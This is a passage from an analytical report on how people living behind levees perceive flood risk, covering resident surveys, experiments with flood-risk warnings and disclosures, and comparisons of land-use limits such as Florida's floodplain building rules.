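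Kates and colleagues warned in 2006 that a stronger flood protection system could encourage further development and make a future catastrophe larger. The city still has low ground that could be developed, and its leaders have decided not to ban building on any of it.

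## Surveys: what people behind levees believe about their risk

Some researchers have surveyed people who live behind levees, because insurance records and the history of New Orleans cannot show what most of them believe about their risk. Two who ran such a survey in California found no earlier study that had directly asked residents behind accredited 100-year levees this question.

### A new subdivision below sea level

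Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed residents of Spanos Park West, a subdivision built in Stockton between 2000 and 2004. The land slopes from about sea level to 1.6 metres below it. They chose the subdivision because its residents were mostly well-paid professionals, who seemed as likely as anyone to know about the risk.

The survey had 20 questions and was mailed to 500 of the 1,284 households, chosen at random. Ten of the homes were vacant or in foreclosure, and 114 of the other 490 households sent usable replies. About three quarters of the respondents had a university degree, and none had ever had a flood at home.

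When asked to rate their flood risk, 59% of respondents chose "low" and 6% "no risk", while 35% chose "medium" or "high". Most thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of a fire is about 4%, compared with 26% for a flood larger than the levee's design flood. Only three people (2.6%) could correctly define a 100-year flood. Another 31% said they understood the term but defined it incorrectly, often as a major flood that comes every 100 years.

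Estate agents had told only 6% of respondents that the subdivision could flood. Two people had asked their agents whether it was in a floodplain, and the agents said no, which was officially correct because the levee was accredited. Another resident contacted City Hall and "was glibly told I had little to worry about".

About 13% had prepared for a flood in some way, such as discussing evacuation routes. If officials advised people to leave, 17% would stay at home, even though winter floodwater in the area is usually colder than 10°C and can kill within an hour.

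Many of the residents Ludy and Kondolf surveyed evidently knew that a flood was possible but had a poor idea of how likely it was. Few saw no risk at all, and 42% were only somewhat confident in the levee or not confident at all. When asked how deep the water would be at their house if the levee broke in a 100-year flood, 46% answered correctly. These figures support a weaker claim than Ludy and Kondolf's conclusion that residents believed the levee protected them from all flooding.

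The response rate of 23% makes all these figures uncertain. If the 114 households were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% who saw little or no risk would be about 9 points either way. But 376 households did not reply, and Ludy and Kondolf did not check whether non-respondents differed from respondents. The share of all surveyed households seeing little or no risk could be anywhere from 15%, if every non-respondent would have rated their risk medium or high, to 92%, if none would have. People who rarely think about floods are probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about them, so the true share may well be higher than 65%.

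The rate of flood insurance in Spanos Park West fits poorly with the idea that residents were complacent. Insurance was voluntary there, yet 20% of respondents had it, compared with a national average of 1% outside the official floodplain. Even if none of the households that failed to reply had a policy, the rate would be nearly 5%. But the national average is a poor benchmark because it includes homes on high ground, which have little reason to insure.

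A similar subdivision on a floodplain without a levee would be a better benchmark, although in the United States the requirement to buy flood insurance would itself have drawn its residents' attention to the risk. The Stockton survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the levee influenced residents' beliefs.

### What people mean by "low"

Someone who calls a 1% yearly chance of flooding "low" may not be mistaken, so it helps to ask for numbers as well as words. Mol, Botzen and colleagues asked for both in a 2018 survey, reported in *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* (2020). Their 1,848 respondents all lived behind dikes with a legal standard of 1 in 1,250 or 1 in 2,000 a year. The invitation did not mention floods, so people interested in the subject were no more likely to take part.

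Fewer than 5% of respondents called the probability of a flood at their house high or very high, but when asked for a figure, most overestimated it. A large group expected a flood at least once in 100 years, and about 10% expected one at least every ten years, while 28% answered that a flood would never happen. A survey with only verbal answer options would have missed most of this disagreement.

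Most respondents also seriously underestimated how high the water could rise in their homes. Someone who overestimates the chance of a flood and underestimates its damage can get the average loss right and still prepare badly. Suppose a homeowner expects a flood once in 125 years that does €5,000 of damage, when the truth is once in 1,250 years and €50,000. The average loss is €40 a year in both cases, but the homeowner will plan for a minor cleanup when the family may need to evacuate.

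Both of the study's benchmarks are open to question. The legal standard leaves out breaches in smaller floods, so some overestimates may be closer to the truth than they look. Mol and colleagues also compared the water level people expected with the maximum possible level, which makes answers more likely to count as underestimates. They argue that expected and maximum levels are close in the Netherlands, where any flood that gets past the dikes would probably be severe.

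Dikes are not needed to explain the pattern, because it also appeared in a survey of 1,035 floodplain residents in New York City, cited by Mol and colleagues. The residents, who had recently been through a major hurricane, generally overestimated the probability of a flood and underestimated the damage.

### Residents with and without a levee

Ansari, Warner and colleagues (2022), in *Protection Motivation Status and Factors Influencing Risk Reduction Measures*, compared three villages by the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Fatepur flooded every year until an embankment was built in the 1990s. Nearby Char Fatepur has no embankment and floods regularly. Kulkandi has no embankment either, but aid organisations have run flood awareness campaigns there and paid for building work.

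About 6% of respondents in Fatepur had raised the earth base of their house, toilet or well, compared with about 50% in Char Fatepur and 72% in Kulkandi. In Fatepur, 57% were unwilling or unmotivated to prepare for floods, compared with 35% in Char Fatepur.

Ansari and colleagues interviewed only 30 households in each village, so the gap between 57% and 35% could be due to chance, but the gap in raised buildings is too large for that. Incomes were similar in Fatepur and Char Fatepur, which makes the comparison fairer, although Char Fatepur is usually cut off from the mainland in the monsoon and would need more preparation anyway.

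However, 47% of Fatepur's residents called their fear of future floods high, compared with 37% in Char Fatepur. They had seen small breaches in 2004, 2016 and 2017 and worried about a bigger one. Raising a house is expensive for a family living on about $33 a month, and an embankment makes the work less likely to be needed. Their lack of preparation could therefore be a reasonable response to rarer floods and low incomes.

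Other surveys ask people directly what they think of their defences. Di Baldassarre describes a survey of four communities in north-eastern Italy, where residents rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statement that protection works make villagers feel safe scored 4.49, which may only mean that the works do make them safer. The statement that the works eliminate the possibility of serious damage scored 3.92, which is better evidence of a mistaken belief.

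It is less clear that such beliefs make people prepare less. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) reports a survey in Tasmania that drew 540 replies, a response rate of about 19%. Modelling indicates that a 1-in-200-year flood would overtop the city's levees. Of the respondents, 15% knew this, while 63% thought the levees could hold back larger floods, including 8% who thought they could hold back any flood. Yet the researchers found no significant link between overestimating the levees and lacking either insurance or a written emergency plan. They measured no other preparations, and 27% of respondents did not know whether they had flood insurance, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link.

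An earlier survey in Lismore, New South Wales, did point to lower preparedness. Business owners said preparing for floods had become less important since the town built its levee in 2005. But only 50 of about 400 businesses took part, and the owners had to recall what they thought before the levee. Together with the German and French surveys in which protected households took more precautions, these results suggest that a levee's effect on preparation varies from place to place.

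### Following the same people over time

A survey taken at one time cannot show that a levee caused the beliefs of the people behind it, because the levee may have attracted people who already held them. Suppose 40 of the 100 households in the invented town considered their risk low before the levee, and 240 of the 300 households that arrive afterwards have never worried about floods. A survey will then find that 280 of 400 households, or 70%, consider their risk low, although nobody has changed their mind. The levee has still made the town less cautious on average, by attracting less cautious people.

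A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show whether beliefs in an area changed because residents changed their minds or because different people moved in. It can also help establish whether a belief or a precaution came first. For this reason, Seebauer and Babcicky surveyed 554 flood-prone Austrian households twice in *(Almost) all Quiet Over One and a Half Years*. They suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed about how beliefs affect precautions because most surveyed people only once and relied on theory to decide which caused which.

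Wong-Parodi, Relihan and Garfin (2024), in *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, questioned 2,774 residents of Texas and Florida about hurricanes up to five times between 2017 and 2022. People who saw a higher risk to themselves tended to prepare more, but as they prepared more over time, they came to see the risk as lower. Someone who has just strengthened their house may therefore look complacent in a single survey. The same process could hide a link between awareness and preparation in a place like Launceston.

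Perceived risk also fell in a quiet period without storms, when respondents put their chance of damage or injury at 9% on average, compared with 13–16% when hurricanes were hitting one or both states. This supports the flood models' assumption that concern fades without reminders.

In *Longitudinal data to explore changes in flood risk awareness and preparedness* (2021), Mondino, Scolobig and colleagues looked for a similar change after a flash flood in Italy in September 2018. They interviewed residents of Negrar in February 2019 and again a year later, and found no significant change in awareness of the risk. But a year is probably too short to detect one. In the 2015 model of Di Baldassarre and colleagues, memory fades by only about 6% a year, which is too little for a small survey to pick up.

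These panels followed people after floods and storms, not through the construction of a levee. To measure how a levee changes beliefs, researchers would need to interview residents before construction and for years afterwards, along with newcomers and people on a similar floodplain without a levee. They would also need to find out why people were calm.

### Not knowing, trusting and accepting

Three households behind a levee may each be uninsured and unprepared for a different reason. One does not know that a flood could reach it. Another knows that floods happen but trusts the authorities to prevent them. A third understands the remaining risk and has decided the house is worth the risk.

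The first household needs to know, preferably before it buys, how likely a flood is over the length of a mortgage and how deep the water could be. It needs both facts because the Dutch survey suggests that people can be right about one and wrong about the other. California now sends a yearly notice to homes behind certain levees, but the first one comes after the purchase. Ludy and Kondolf suggest marking possible flood depths in new subdivisions, as old European towns mark the heights of past floods.

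General flood warnings are less likely to affect the second household, because it believes somebody has already dealt with the problem. One Stockton respondent, a consultant to developers, acknowledged a "theoretical flood risk" but thought strong levees were the right answer to it. Another wrote that "FEMA set new standards and this should be safe". The authority that such people trust needs to tell them what its levee cannot do and what it expects them to do themselves. It must also deserve their trust. In New Orleans, independent inspection of the floodwalls would have helped residents more than a leaflet.

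The evidence on whether trust affects how people judge flood risk is mixed. Mol and colleagues found that Dutch homeowners who trusted the maintenance of the dikes estimated their flood risk about the same as those who did not. They cite an earlier Dutch study in which people who trusted local flood managers thought a flood less likely. Trust can also affect people's behaviour without changing their estimate of the risk, if they assume that preparing is the government's job. Earlier studies cited in *Trust and the communication of flood risks* found that people who felt protected by public authorities did less to protect their own homes.

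The third household is the informed buyer of the economic models, so another warning would add nothing. The right policy is to make sure it pays for its own risk, for example through fairly priced insurance, and has a way to get out. Ludy and Kondolf point out that people can accept a risk voluntarily only if they know about it and could avoid it. Some Bangladeshi villagers said it was best to do nothing about floods because nobody can control nature. With incomes as low as theirs, they may simply be resigned to flooding, and giving them money to raise their houses would help more than warning them or charging them an insurance premium.

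It is hard to tell how many residents accept the risk. In Launceston, 68% said they would not tolerate floodwater in their home or business, and only 4% were confident that they could. But a person can find a flood intolerable and still accept a small chance of one, as people do with house fires. Researchers would learn more by giving residents the best estimate of their own risk and asking whether it changes their plans. Those who hadn't known about the risk might reconsider, those who trust the authorities might doubt that the figure applies to them, and those who had accepted the risk should already have taken it into account.

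## Notices, disclosures and experiments: whether warnings change behaviour

Several researchers have given homeowners or house hunters an estimate of their flood risk and recorded how they responded. Hardly any of these studies focus on people who live behind levees. California warns such people in a yearly letter, which state law has required since 2010.

### California's yearly letter

In 2007 California's legislature recognised that the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys faced a flood risk second only to that of New Orleans, and passed a group of flood laws. According to *2007 California Flood Legislation* (2023), the laws dealt with weaknesses in flood defences, the supply of information about flood risk, and the links between land-use planning and flood management. Section 9121 of the California Water Code (2008) requires the state's Department of Water Resources to send a written warning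 by 1 September each year to everyone who owns land in a "levee flood protection zone", the area that could flood if one of the valleys' main levees failed.

The letter must state that the property is behind a levee, and that levees "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk of flooding and can fail catastrophically. It must also give a website address for more information and, if available, the level of flood risk and a map. The state must recommend flood insurance and explain how to buy it from the federal programme. The department can add anything else it considers relevant.

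In *DWR Notifies Central Valley Property Owners* (2012), the department announced that it was writing to nearly 275,000 owners in 17 counties. Owners could also type an address into a website to see where floodwater might come from and how deep it could be. Officials in Louisiana planned to use the letters as a model for their own notices around New Orleans.

The department's *Flood Frequently Asked Questions* page defines residual risk much as engineers do, and warns that improving a levee can increase flood risk if more building follows. The maps of the zones show whether the water could be at least three feet deep, except where the depth is unknown, but they do not show how often a flood might come. They also have no legal force, so being in a zone does not require anyone to buy insurance.

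The compulsory wording may therefore repeat what many owners already know. Residents in the Stockton survey mostly lacked a sense of how likely a flood is, and the letter must include that likelihood only if the state has an estimate.

The letter also comes late, because the state sends it to people who already own the property. A new owner can still buy insurance or plan an escape route, but can no longer choose another house without paying to move. The law does not require a letter to tenants.

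An earlier warning would not persuade every buyer. In 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *New Homeowners Rolling the Dice on State's Rivers* described a loan officer who had just bought a $700,000 house in Mossdale Landing, a new Central Valley development. He had paid little attention to the builder's flood disclosure and said it would not have changed his mind. He also reckoned that a comparable house in the San Francisco Bay Area would cost twice as much. If the yearly chance of a flood were 1 in 100, the average loss would be $7,000 a year even if a flood destroyed the full $700,000. Many informed buyers would accept that to save $700,000, so his answer could reflect either complacency or a sensible choice.

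Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the letters, so their effect on insurance, preparation and house prices is unknown. The state could run a cheap test by randomly sending owners one of two versions, one with the required wording and the other adding the chance of a flood over a 30-year mortgage, and then comparing insurance records. If about a fifth of the owners had insurance, a test that split 275,000 letters equally would have a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points.

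### Telling owners about their own homes

Conell-Price and Mulder (2025), in *Does Good News Wash out the Bad?*, tested a much more specific warning. In spring 2021, they surveyed 884 American homeowners and divided them at random into three groups. The first group (414 people) saw a detailed assessment of their own property from the First Street Foundation, a non-profit that models flood risk for individual homes across the United States. The assessment stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. The second group (243 people) read only that their property had some chance of flooding each year and that a flood could do significant damage, a message similar to California's. The remaining 227 people received no information.

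Homeowners who had overestimated their risk, compared with the First Street model, lowered their estimates after seeing the assessment, while those who had underestimated it barely changed theirs. Conell-Price and Mulder estimate that the assessment would reduce take-up of voluntary insurance by more than five percentage points among homeowners at lower risk. They based this estimate on people's stated beliefs and did not observe any purchases.

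An accurate warning can lower average concern even when most people underestimate the risk. Suppose 100 households each face a 1% chance of a flood every year. Forty believe the chance is 3% and sixty believe it is 0.2%, so the average belief is 1.32%. All of them then receive a letter with the correct figure. If the forty lower their estimate to 2% and the sixty, whom the letter was meant to alarm, ignore it, the average falls to 0.92%.

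The homeowners who underestimated their risk were also more confident in their beliefs, which may explain why they changed so little. Conell-Price and Mulder looked for evidence that these homeowners had good reasons for their confidence, such as having raised their house or knowing something about the site that the model missed, but found none.

If the worried homeowners were wrong, there is nothing wrong with correcting them, and some may have been paying for insurance they didn't need. But when people at lower risk cancel and people at higher risk don't sign up, the average claim per policy rises and the insurer has to raise the price.

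A warning's effect can also wear off. In *The impact of environmental risk information on beliefs and home insurance decisions*, Burro, Castagnetti and colleagues (2026) studied potential customers for home insurance in Italy, where only 6% of homes are insured against natural disasters. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 Italian homes face a medium or high risk from earthquakes, landslides, floods or coastal erosion, and how many of 1,000 homes like their own a disaster would hit within five years. Some participants then read official figures, which were considerably worse than most people had guessed, while a control group received no further information.

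Participants who read the figures raised their estimates for the country and for their own homes, and became more interested in insurance. When Burro and colleagues surveyed them again two months later, both estimates had returned to their original level. These participants were more likely to have asked for an insurance quote, but the number who had bought or altered a policy did not change significantly. Many of those without insurance cited its cost or doubted that insurers would pay.

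Learning may not fully explain the first change in beliefs. Burro and colleagues also asked how many of 1,000 past deaths in Italy were due to circulatory disease, and the disaster figures raised those answers too, though by less. Some participants had probably become gloomier in general or had simply started to give higher numbers.

The new beliefs faded far faster than flood memories do in the models of Di Baldassarre and colleagues, which fits their claim that experience matters more than information. If a Californian owner's concern faded as quickly as in Italy, a letter sent at the start of September would lose its effect by November, before most of the winter flood season. The owner would need to buy insurance or make a plan within those few weeks.

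### Telling buyers before they choose

Buyers can respond to a warning by choosing another house, and a large experiment suggests that many do. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which was run with Redfin, an American property website and estate agency. In late 2020, Redfin randomly divided 17.5 million users and showed some of them each home's flood score, from 1 to 10, and its chance of flooding over 30 years. The scores, which came from the First Street Foundation, appeared about two-thirds of the way down each page, and users could not filter their searches by them.

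People who had been looking at high-risk homes gradually moved towards safer ones. After two months, the homes they viewed had 12% lower flood risk than those viewed by the control group, and the homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower. They kept to the same price range and number of bedrooms, but accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for walking and cycling. The scores made little difference to the searches of people who had been looking at safer homes, and did not change how many users toured a home, made an offer or completed a purchase.

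The response was largest for homes that First Street rated as high-risk but the federal maps did not, which make up about 2.5% of American homes. Buyers were most likely to learn something new from the scores of these homes, so this is good evidence that many had not known about the risk. The scores also had a larger effect on people searching far from home, who presumably knew less about the local rivers. Fairweather and colleagues found no significant difference between richer and poorer users, between Republican and Democratic counties, or between counties with and without a recent flood. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of them works for Redfin, but random assignment on this scale makes the main comparison hard to dismiss.

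A warning that changes where one person buys does not necessarily reduce flood damage. If a warned buyer turns down a house and somebody else moves in, the flood will still reach an occupied house. Exposure falls only if warnings discourage building or leave homes empty.

Lee (2025), in *Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information*, found signs that this happens. Between 1992 and 2003, 26 American states began requiring home sellers to fill in a form about known defects, with at least one question on flooding. Most forms include a question on whether the property is in the Special Flood Hazard Area, and many include one on past flood damage. The official maps were already public, but Lee cites an earlier study in which only 14% of buyers in high-risk areas had learned of the risk before buying.

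Lee compared small areas on either side of the official flood boundary, before and after each state introduced a seller's form with a question about flooding. Risk changes gradually across the boundary, while the answer on the form switches from no to yes. Disclosure reduced the population just inside the boundary by 7%. This was because fewer people moved in, and less development followed, not because residents left in unusual numbers. Lee found no such effect in five other states that introduced a seller's form without a question about flooding.

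Lee also reports that disclosure cut a community's yearly chance of having any flood damage by 2.7 percentage points, or 38%. The fall in population can explain only a small part of this. If every house in the flood zone were equally likely to be damaged, removing 7% of them would lower the chance of at least one damaged house by at most 7%. People may have avoided the most dangerous streets, or prepared better once they knew the risk. The damage records also cover only insured homes, so they would miss any change among uninsured ones. The population result is firmer and more relevant to the levee effect.

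Warnings to buyers also affect existing homeowners by lowering the price of their homes. *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026) compares homes just above and just below the point at which property websites change a home's First Street label from "severe" to "extreme". Homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less, or $9,900 on a $300,000 house, and took a week longer to sell. Their buyers had incomes 5.3% lower, mainly because the lower prices attracted them, so the risk passed to people with less money to recover from a flood.

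### Flood zones, premiums and default options

The official flood map is also a warning, and it has legal and financial consequences. Mulder (2021), in *Mismeasuring Risk*, studied homes that a revised map had moved into the Special Flood Hazard Area. The federal insurance programme kept their premiums at the old level for two years, so changes in insurance during that period were not a response to price. The share of these homes with insurance more than doubled in that time, compared with homes in the same postal area that stayed outside the zone.

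Some of those owners bought insurance because their lenders now required it. To separate the effect of this requirement from a change in beliefs, Mulder asked 2,167 homeowners in high-risk coastal areas whether they had insurance by choice. Owners outside the official zone were about 14 percentage points less likely to buy it voluntarily than owners inside the zone with a similar risk, even though their premiums were 60% lower. They also thought their risk was lower, and seem to have taken the absence of an official label as a sign of safety.

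Some households drop their flood insurance when a new map takes their property out of the high-risk zone. Weill (2023), in *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information*, studied the digital flood maps that FEMA released between 2005 and 2019. One household bought insurance for every five properties moved into the zone, and one dropped it for every five moved out. The new maps moved about 1 million properties in and more than 2.4 million out, and overall they reduced the number of policies by about 100,000.

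Weill also found that when a map moved some homes into the zone, neighbours just outside it bought more insurance. No law required them to, so their response must have come from what they believed about the risk. But where FEMA put an existing map online without changing the boundaries, making it easier for people to look up their zone had no detectable effect on insurance. California's address-lookup website may have the same limitation, since owners have to look for the information themselves.

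Another approach is to change what happens when a homeowner does nothing. *Default options and insurance demand* (Robinson et al., 2023) compared homeowners offered a policy that included flood cover unless they removed it with others who had to add the cover at extra cost. Among Dutch homeowners with little or no experience of floods, including the cover raised the share who chose it by 17–18 percentage points. In the United Kingdom it had no overall effect, but it increased cover among people who disliked risk and among those who had neither been through a flood nor bought flood insurance.

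The effect is large, even though the change teaches people nothing. The change would help an uninsured household pay for repairs but wouldn't prompt it to plan an evacuation, which matters most behind a levee on a deep floodplain.

### Explaining the numbers and getting attention

If people ignore flood warnings because they don't understand probabilities, a short lesson on them should make insurance more attractive. Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of behaviorally informed interventions on flood insurance demand*, tested this with 331 people recruited online, who each said what they would pay to insure an imaginary home. A control group saw the yearly chance of a flood. A second group saw the same figure with a lesson on how to interpret it. A third saw the chance over 30 years, and a fourth saw the 30-year chance with information about American coastal floods, including photographs.

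People given the lesson were willing to pay less than the control group. Compared with the lesson, the 30-year figure raised the amount by about $11 a month, and the 30-year figure with photographs raised it by about $21. In *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Close the Flood Insurance Gap* (2020), Bradt advises officials to state the risk over longer periods and use memorable examples, because a yearly probability attracts less attention.

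That advice assumes that more insurance is the right outcome. Someone who has just learned what a 1% yearly chance means may reasonably decide that insurance is worth less than they had thought. The 30-year figure is just as accurate, but it can mislead when it appears beside a monthly price. A premium of $50 a month comes to $18,000 over 30 years, which is the sum to weigh against a 26% chance of a flood over the same period. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, so the result is a reason to be cautious about lessons in probability but doesn't prove that they backfire.

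A later experiment tried to distinguish between what people learn from a warning and the attention it attracts. In *Information versus attention in flood risk disclosure*, Albarracín and Hyde (2026) asked 1,498 people to choose between real Gulf Coast properties, with no money at stake. Some saw no flood disclosure, while others saw one of four formats. Albarracín and Hyde also measured how each format changed people's beliefs and calculated how much a person who used the information correctly would change their choices.

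People's choices changed four to six times as much as that calculation justified. Without a disclosure, insurance costs hardly affected which property they chose. When they saw a precise estimate of the premium, they were willing to pay an extra $3.34 a year in housing costs to avoid each dollar of it.

Overreacting to a warning can also leave people worse off. In the invented town, a fair premium for a $300,000 house behind the levee is $1,500 a year. A household that gains $3,000 a year from living there should move in. If it treats each dollar of premium as $3.34, the insurance will seem to cost $5,010, so it will stay away and give up a net benefit of $1,500 a year. A household may have good reason to pay more than a dollar to avoid a dollar of premium, since a high premium may also be a sign that the price will rise later or that a flood would cause losses the policy doesn't cover. But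 the gap between $1 and $3.34 is large, and an official who judges a warning only by how many people it deters could easily choose one that deters too many.

The finding also makes it harder to use accurate notices to tell informed buyers from complacent ones. If a prominent notice can make people give too much weight to a cost they already knew about, it could reduce demand among informed buyers too. This objection applies less to the Redfin results than to most, because the effect was concentrated among homes whose risk the official maps had missed.

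### Comparing the warnings

The warnings differ in who received them, at what point, and what else came with them.

| Warning | Recipients and timing | Detail | Attached action or price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's letter | Owners, every year | Home is behind a levee; likelihood if available | Advice to insure | Unknown |
| First Street assessment | Owners, once in a survey | Own home | None | High estimates fell; low ones barely changed |
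| Italian disaster figures | Potential insurance customers, once in a survey | Whole country | None | Concern rose, then returned to its old level within two months |
| Redfin scores | Buyers, during their search | Each home | None | Offers moved to safer homes |
| Seller's form | Buyers, usually before completion | Usually inside or outside the official zone | Insurance duty for many homes in the zone | 7% fewer residents in the zone |
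| Revised flood map | Owners, when the zone changed | Inside or outside the official zone | Insurance duty for many; old price for two years | Share insured more than doubled |

The warnings that clearly changed behaviour either reached people who could still choose another home or came with a duty to insure. Detail alone was not enough, because the First Street assessment gave owners at least as much information as Redfin gave its users but did not clearly change what they did. This comparison is rough, because the two surveys with the weakest results mainly measured beliefs, and each was far too small to detect the modest changes that would show up among millions of house hunters. A randomised trial that sent the same assessment to buyers and settled owners, then tracked their insurance, would be a fairer test of timing.

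### Applying the results behind levees

None of these experiments set out to measure how people behind levees respond. Some of the homes in the national studies must have been behind levees, and many of the Dutch homeowners probably lived behind them too, but the researchers did not separate these groups from the rest.

Levees could weaken the warnings that worked elsewhere. The clearest case is the seller's form, which usually asks whether the property is in the Special Flood Hazard Area. Accrediting a levee takes land behind it out of that area, so the seller of a new house there can truthfully answer no. If a "yes" keeps some people away, as Lee found, accreditation removes that deterrent. Mulder's survey similarly implies that residents would take the new map as a sign of safety and buy less insurance. Vinnakota's uncertain estimate suggests instead that insurance recovered after accreditation,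 but premiums fell at the same time, which could explain the recovery.

Flood scores for individual homes can also miss the risk that a levee will fail. Cooper, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information*, reported that First Street's model included the locations of flood defences but did not yet account for whether they would perform as designed in a future climate. A house behind a badly built levee could therefore get a score that understates its risk. In New Orleans before Katrina, such a score would have had the same error as the official design standard.

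Buyers also need a safer alternative nearby. Fairweather and colleagues found that flood scores had a large effect in postal areas where they varied widely from house to house, and no effect where they were nearly uniform. Homes in a low, flat district behind a single levee may all have similar scores, so a buyer who wants to live there cannot avoid the risk by choosing another street.

A strong levee makes it more likely that an accurate warning will reassure people. In Mol and colleagues' survey of Dutch homeowners, most overestimated the chance of a flood and most underestimated how deep the water would be. If they responded like Conell-Price and Mulder's homeowners, a letter giving the official probability would reassure those who had overestimated it and have little effect on those who thought a flood would never happen. A letter that also gave the depth might persuade even the reassured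 to plan an evacuation, but none of these studies tested the effect of depth separately.

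## Policy comparisons: land-use limits against risk warnings

A warning reduces flood losses only if someone reads it and changes a decision. A land-use limit applies earlier, to anyone who wants to build. It may forbid houses on dangerous ground or allow them only if they meet conditions such as having a raised floor.

### The case for each

Land-use limits work even if nobody understands the probability of a flood. In the Dutch survey, 28% of homeowners thought a flood would never reach their house. A raised floor would protect them as well as it protects their better-informed neighbours, and it would also protect whoever buys the house forty years later. Limits that prevent building also save taxpayers the cost of helping to rebuild flooded houses. Officials can set a limit without knowing how likely a flood is, because the depth of water behind a failed levee depends largely on the height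 of the ground, which surveyors can measure. The published chance of failure may be badly wrong, as it was in New Orleans.

Warnings leave the decision to the people who will live with the consequences, and they don't block houses whose benefits outweigh their flood risk. They can also reach people in existing homes, which a limit on new building doesn't change.

Whether a ban or a warning works better depends on who wants to move in. Suppose 300 households are considering building behind the levee in the invented town, where flooding costs each of them an average of $1,500 a year. Some would gain $5,000 a year from the site and should build, while the rest would gain only $500 and should not. If nobody knows about the risk, all 300 build. A ban stops all of them. Suppose a warning stops half of those who should not build and none of the others.

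| Households gaining $500 / $5,000 | Yearly net gain with no policy | With a ban | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 | $600,000 | 0 | $650,000 |
| 280 / 20 | −$210,000 | 0 | −$70,000 |

The warning does better in the first row because a ban would prevent 200 houses worth building. The ban does better in the second row because most of the houses are not worth building, and too many of them would be built despite a warning. The table assumes that households pay for their own losses. If taxpayers paid for all of them, a fully informed household would still build for a gain of $500, and a warning would achieve nothing.

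Warnings can also move risk onto the public. In the study by Billings and colleagues, buyers of the discounted "extreme"-risk homes were more likely to use federally insured mortgages.

### What the federal rules achieved in Florida

Federal building rules in the Special Flood Hazard Area are the main land-use limit in the United States. They require raised floors but do not ban houses.

*The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) measured the effects of flood-zone building rules in Florida. It compared land within 2,000 feet of the zone boundary on the first flood maps of eleven counties, most of them from 1977 to 1984. Using today's boundary would have skewed the comparison, because owners can ask FEMA to take their plots out of the zone, and owners of built-up land have the most reason to ask. Aerial photographs from around the time of the first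 maps show no jump in development at the original boundary. By 2016 a jump had appeared, and new building since 1980 was 18% lower just inside the zone than just outside.

Some of the houses that were not built in the zone were built on the other side of the boundary instead, so the gap between the two sides overstates how far building fell in the zone as a whole. Ostriker and Russo corrected for this with a model of the housing market and estimated a fall of 15.5%, or about 117,000 houses. Among the houses that developers still built in the zone, the rules raised the share standing above the 100-year flood level from about 60% to 90%.

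The model implies that these changes together cut expected flood damage to new houses by 60%. The rules worked mainly by lowering vulnerability, since raising houses accounted for three quarters of the reduction. The other quarter came from reducing exposure by building on safer ground.

The rules were also expensive. Ostriker and Russo estimate that compliance adds 25% to the cost of building a house, while raising an average house prevents damage worth about 11% of its value. Raising houses is worth the cost on the most dangerous land, but not on the safer parts of the zone. Overall, the policy provides at most about a tenth of the benefit of a well-targeted one, and it may do net harm. Ostriker and Russo propose instead taxing each new house by the amount of flood damage expected there. The tax would reduce damage about as much as the present rules do, while allowing more houses on moderately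 risky land and fewer on the riskiest. They estimate the gain at more than $2,700 per new house.

The case against the rules is weaker than these figures suggest. Ostriker and Russo inferred the 25% from prices and building patterns, with wide margins of error. An interview partly supports the estimate, since the wall needed to raise a house can add $100,000 to its cost. Their calculations include property damage but not deaths, which would matter much more in a deep basin behind a levee. Florida is also an expensive place to limit building because nearly half its land lies in the zone. Ostriker and Russo point out that a ban over so large an area could make safe land so expensive that building on the floodplain would cost less, even after paying for the floods. A limit costs much less where there is plenty of high ground nearby.

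They also found that raised houses sold for no more than similar houses at ground level, although insurance premiums reflected about three quarters of the difference in risk. This counts against relying on buyers. Buyers may have misjudged the danger, or they may have expected the government to pay for repairs. Prices alone are not enough to tell which, and a warning would help only if buyers had misjudged the danger.

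### How many places avoid their floodplains

Florida's rules apply across the country, but local governments vary in how much building they allow. Agopian, Hino and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, built an index that compares 18,548 communities. For each one,

index = share of new development on the floodplain ÷ share of developable land on the floodplain.

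A community that placed its new buildings at random would score 1. A community with half of its land in the floodplain and a quarter of its new buildings there would score 0.5.

Between 2001 and 2019, 74% of communities scored below 1 on the index, and 87% did on a version that counts only new homes. Americans still built 844,000 homes on the floodplain in those years, but they would have built about 2.1 million there if they had chosen sites at random within each community. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) took the result as a sign that most governments make some real attempt to keep development away from rivers and coasts.

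That reading gives the governments too much credit, because people avoided low ground long before anybody regulated it, and the index counts marsh as developable land although it is costly to build on. Random siting is useful for comparing places, but it is not an estimate of what would have happened without limits. The differences between states are more informative. North Carolina and New Jersey have similar shares of their developable land on the floodplain, at 16% and 15%, but North Carolina put 3.7% of its new homes there, while New Jersey put 17%. The gap could come from policy or from New Jersey's crowded coast.

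A state with a good score can also build many homes on its floodplain. Florida scores 0.52 for housing, meaning its developers used the floodplain about half as much as random siting would imply. But 40% of its developable land is floodplain, so they still built 398,000 homes there, 47% of the national total.

A more serious limitation for studying the levee effect is that the index doesn't count land behind an accredited levee as floodplain, because Agopian and colleagues define the floodplain as the Special Flood Hazard Area. Suppose FEMA accredits a levee that takes nine-tenths of a town's developable floodplain out of that area. If the town then puts its next 100 houses behind the levee, it scores zero, the best possible result, though all 100 would flood if the levee failed. The index therefore can't confirm the suggestion by Ding and co-authors that regulation gradually reversed the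 faster growth they found behind levees.

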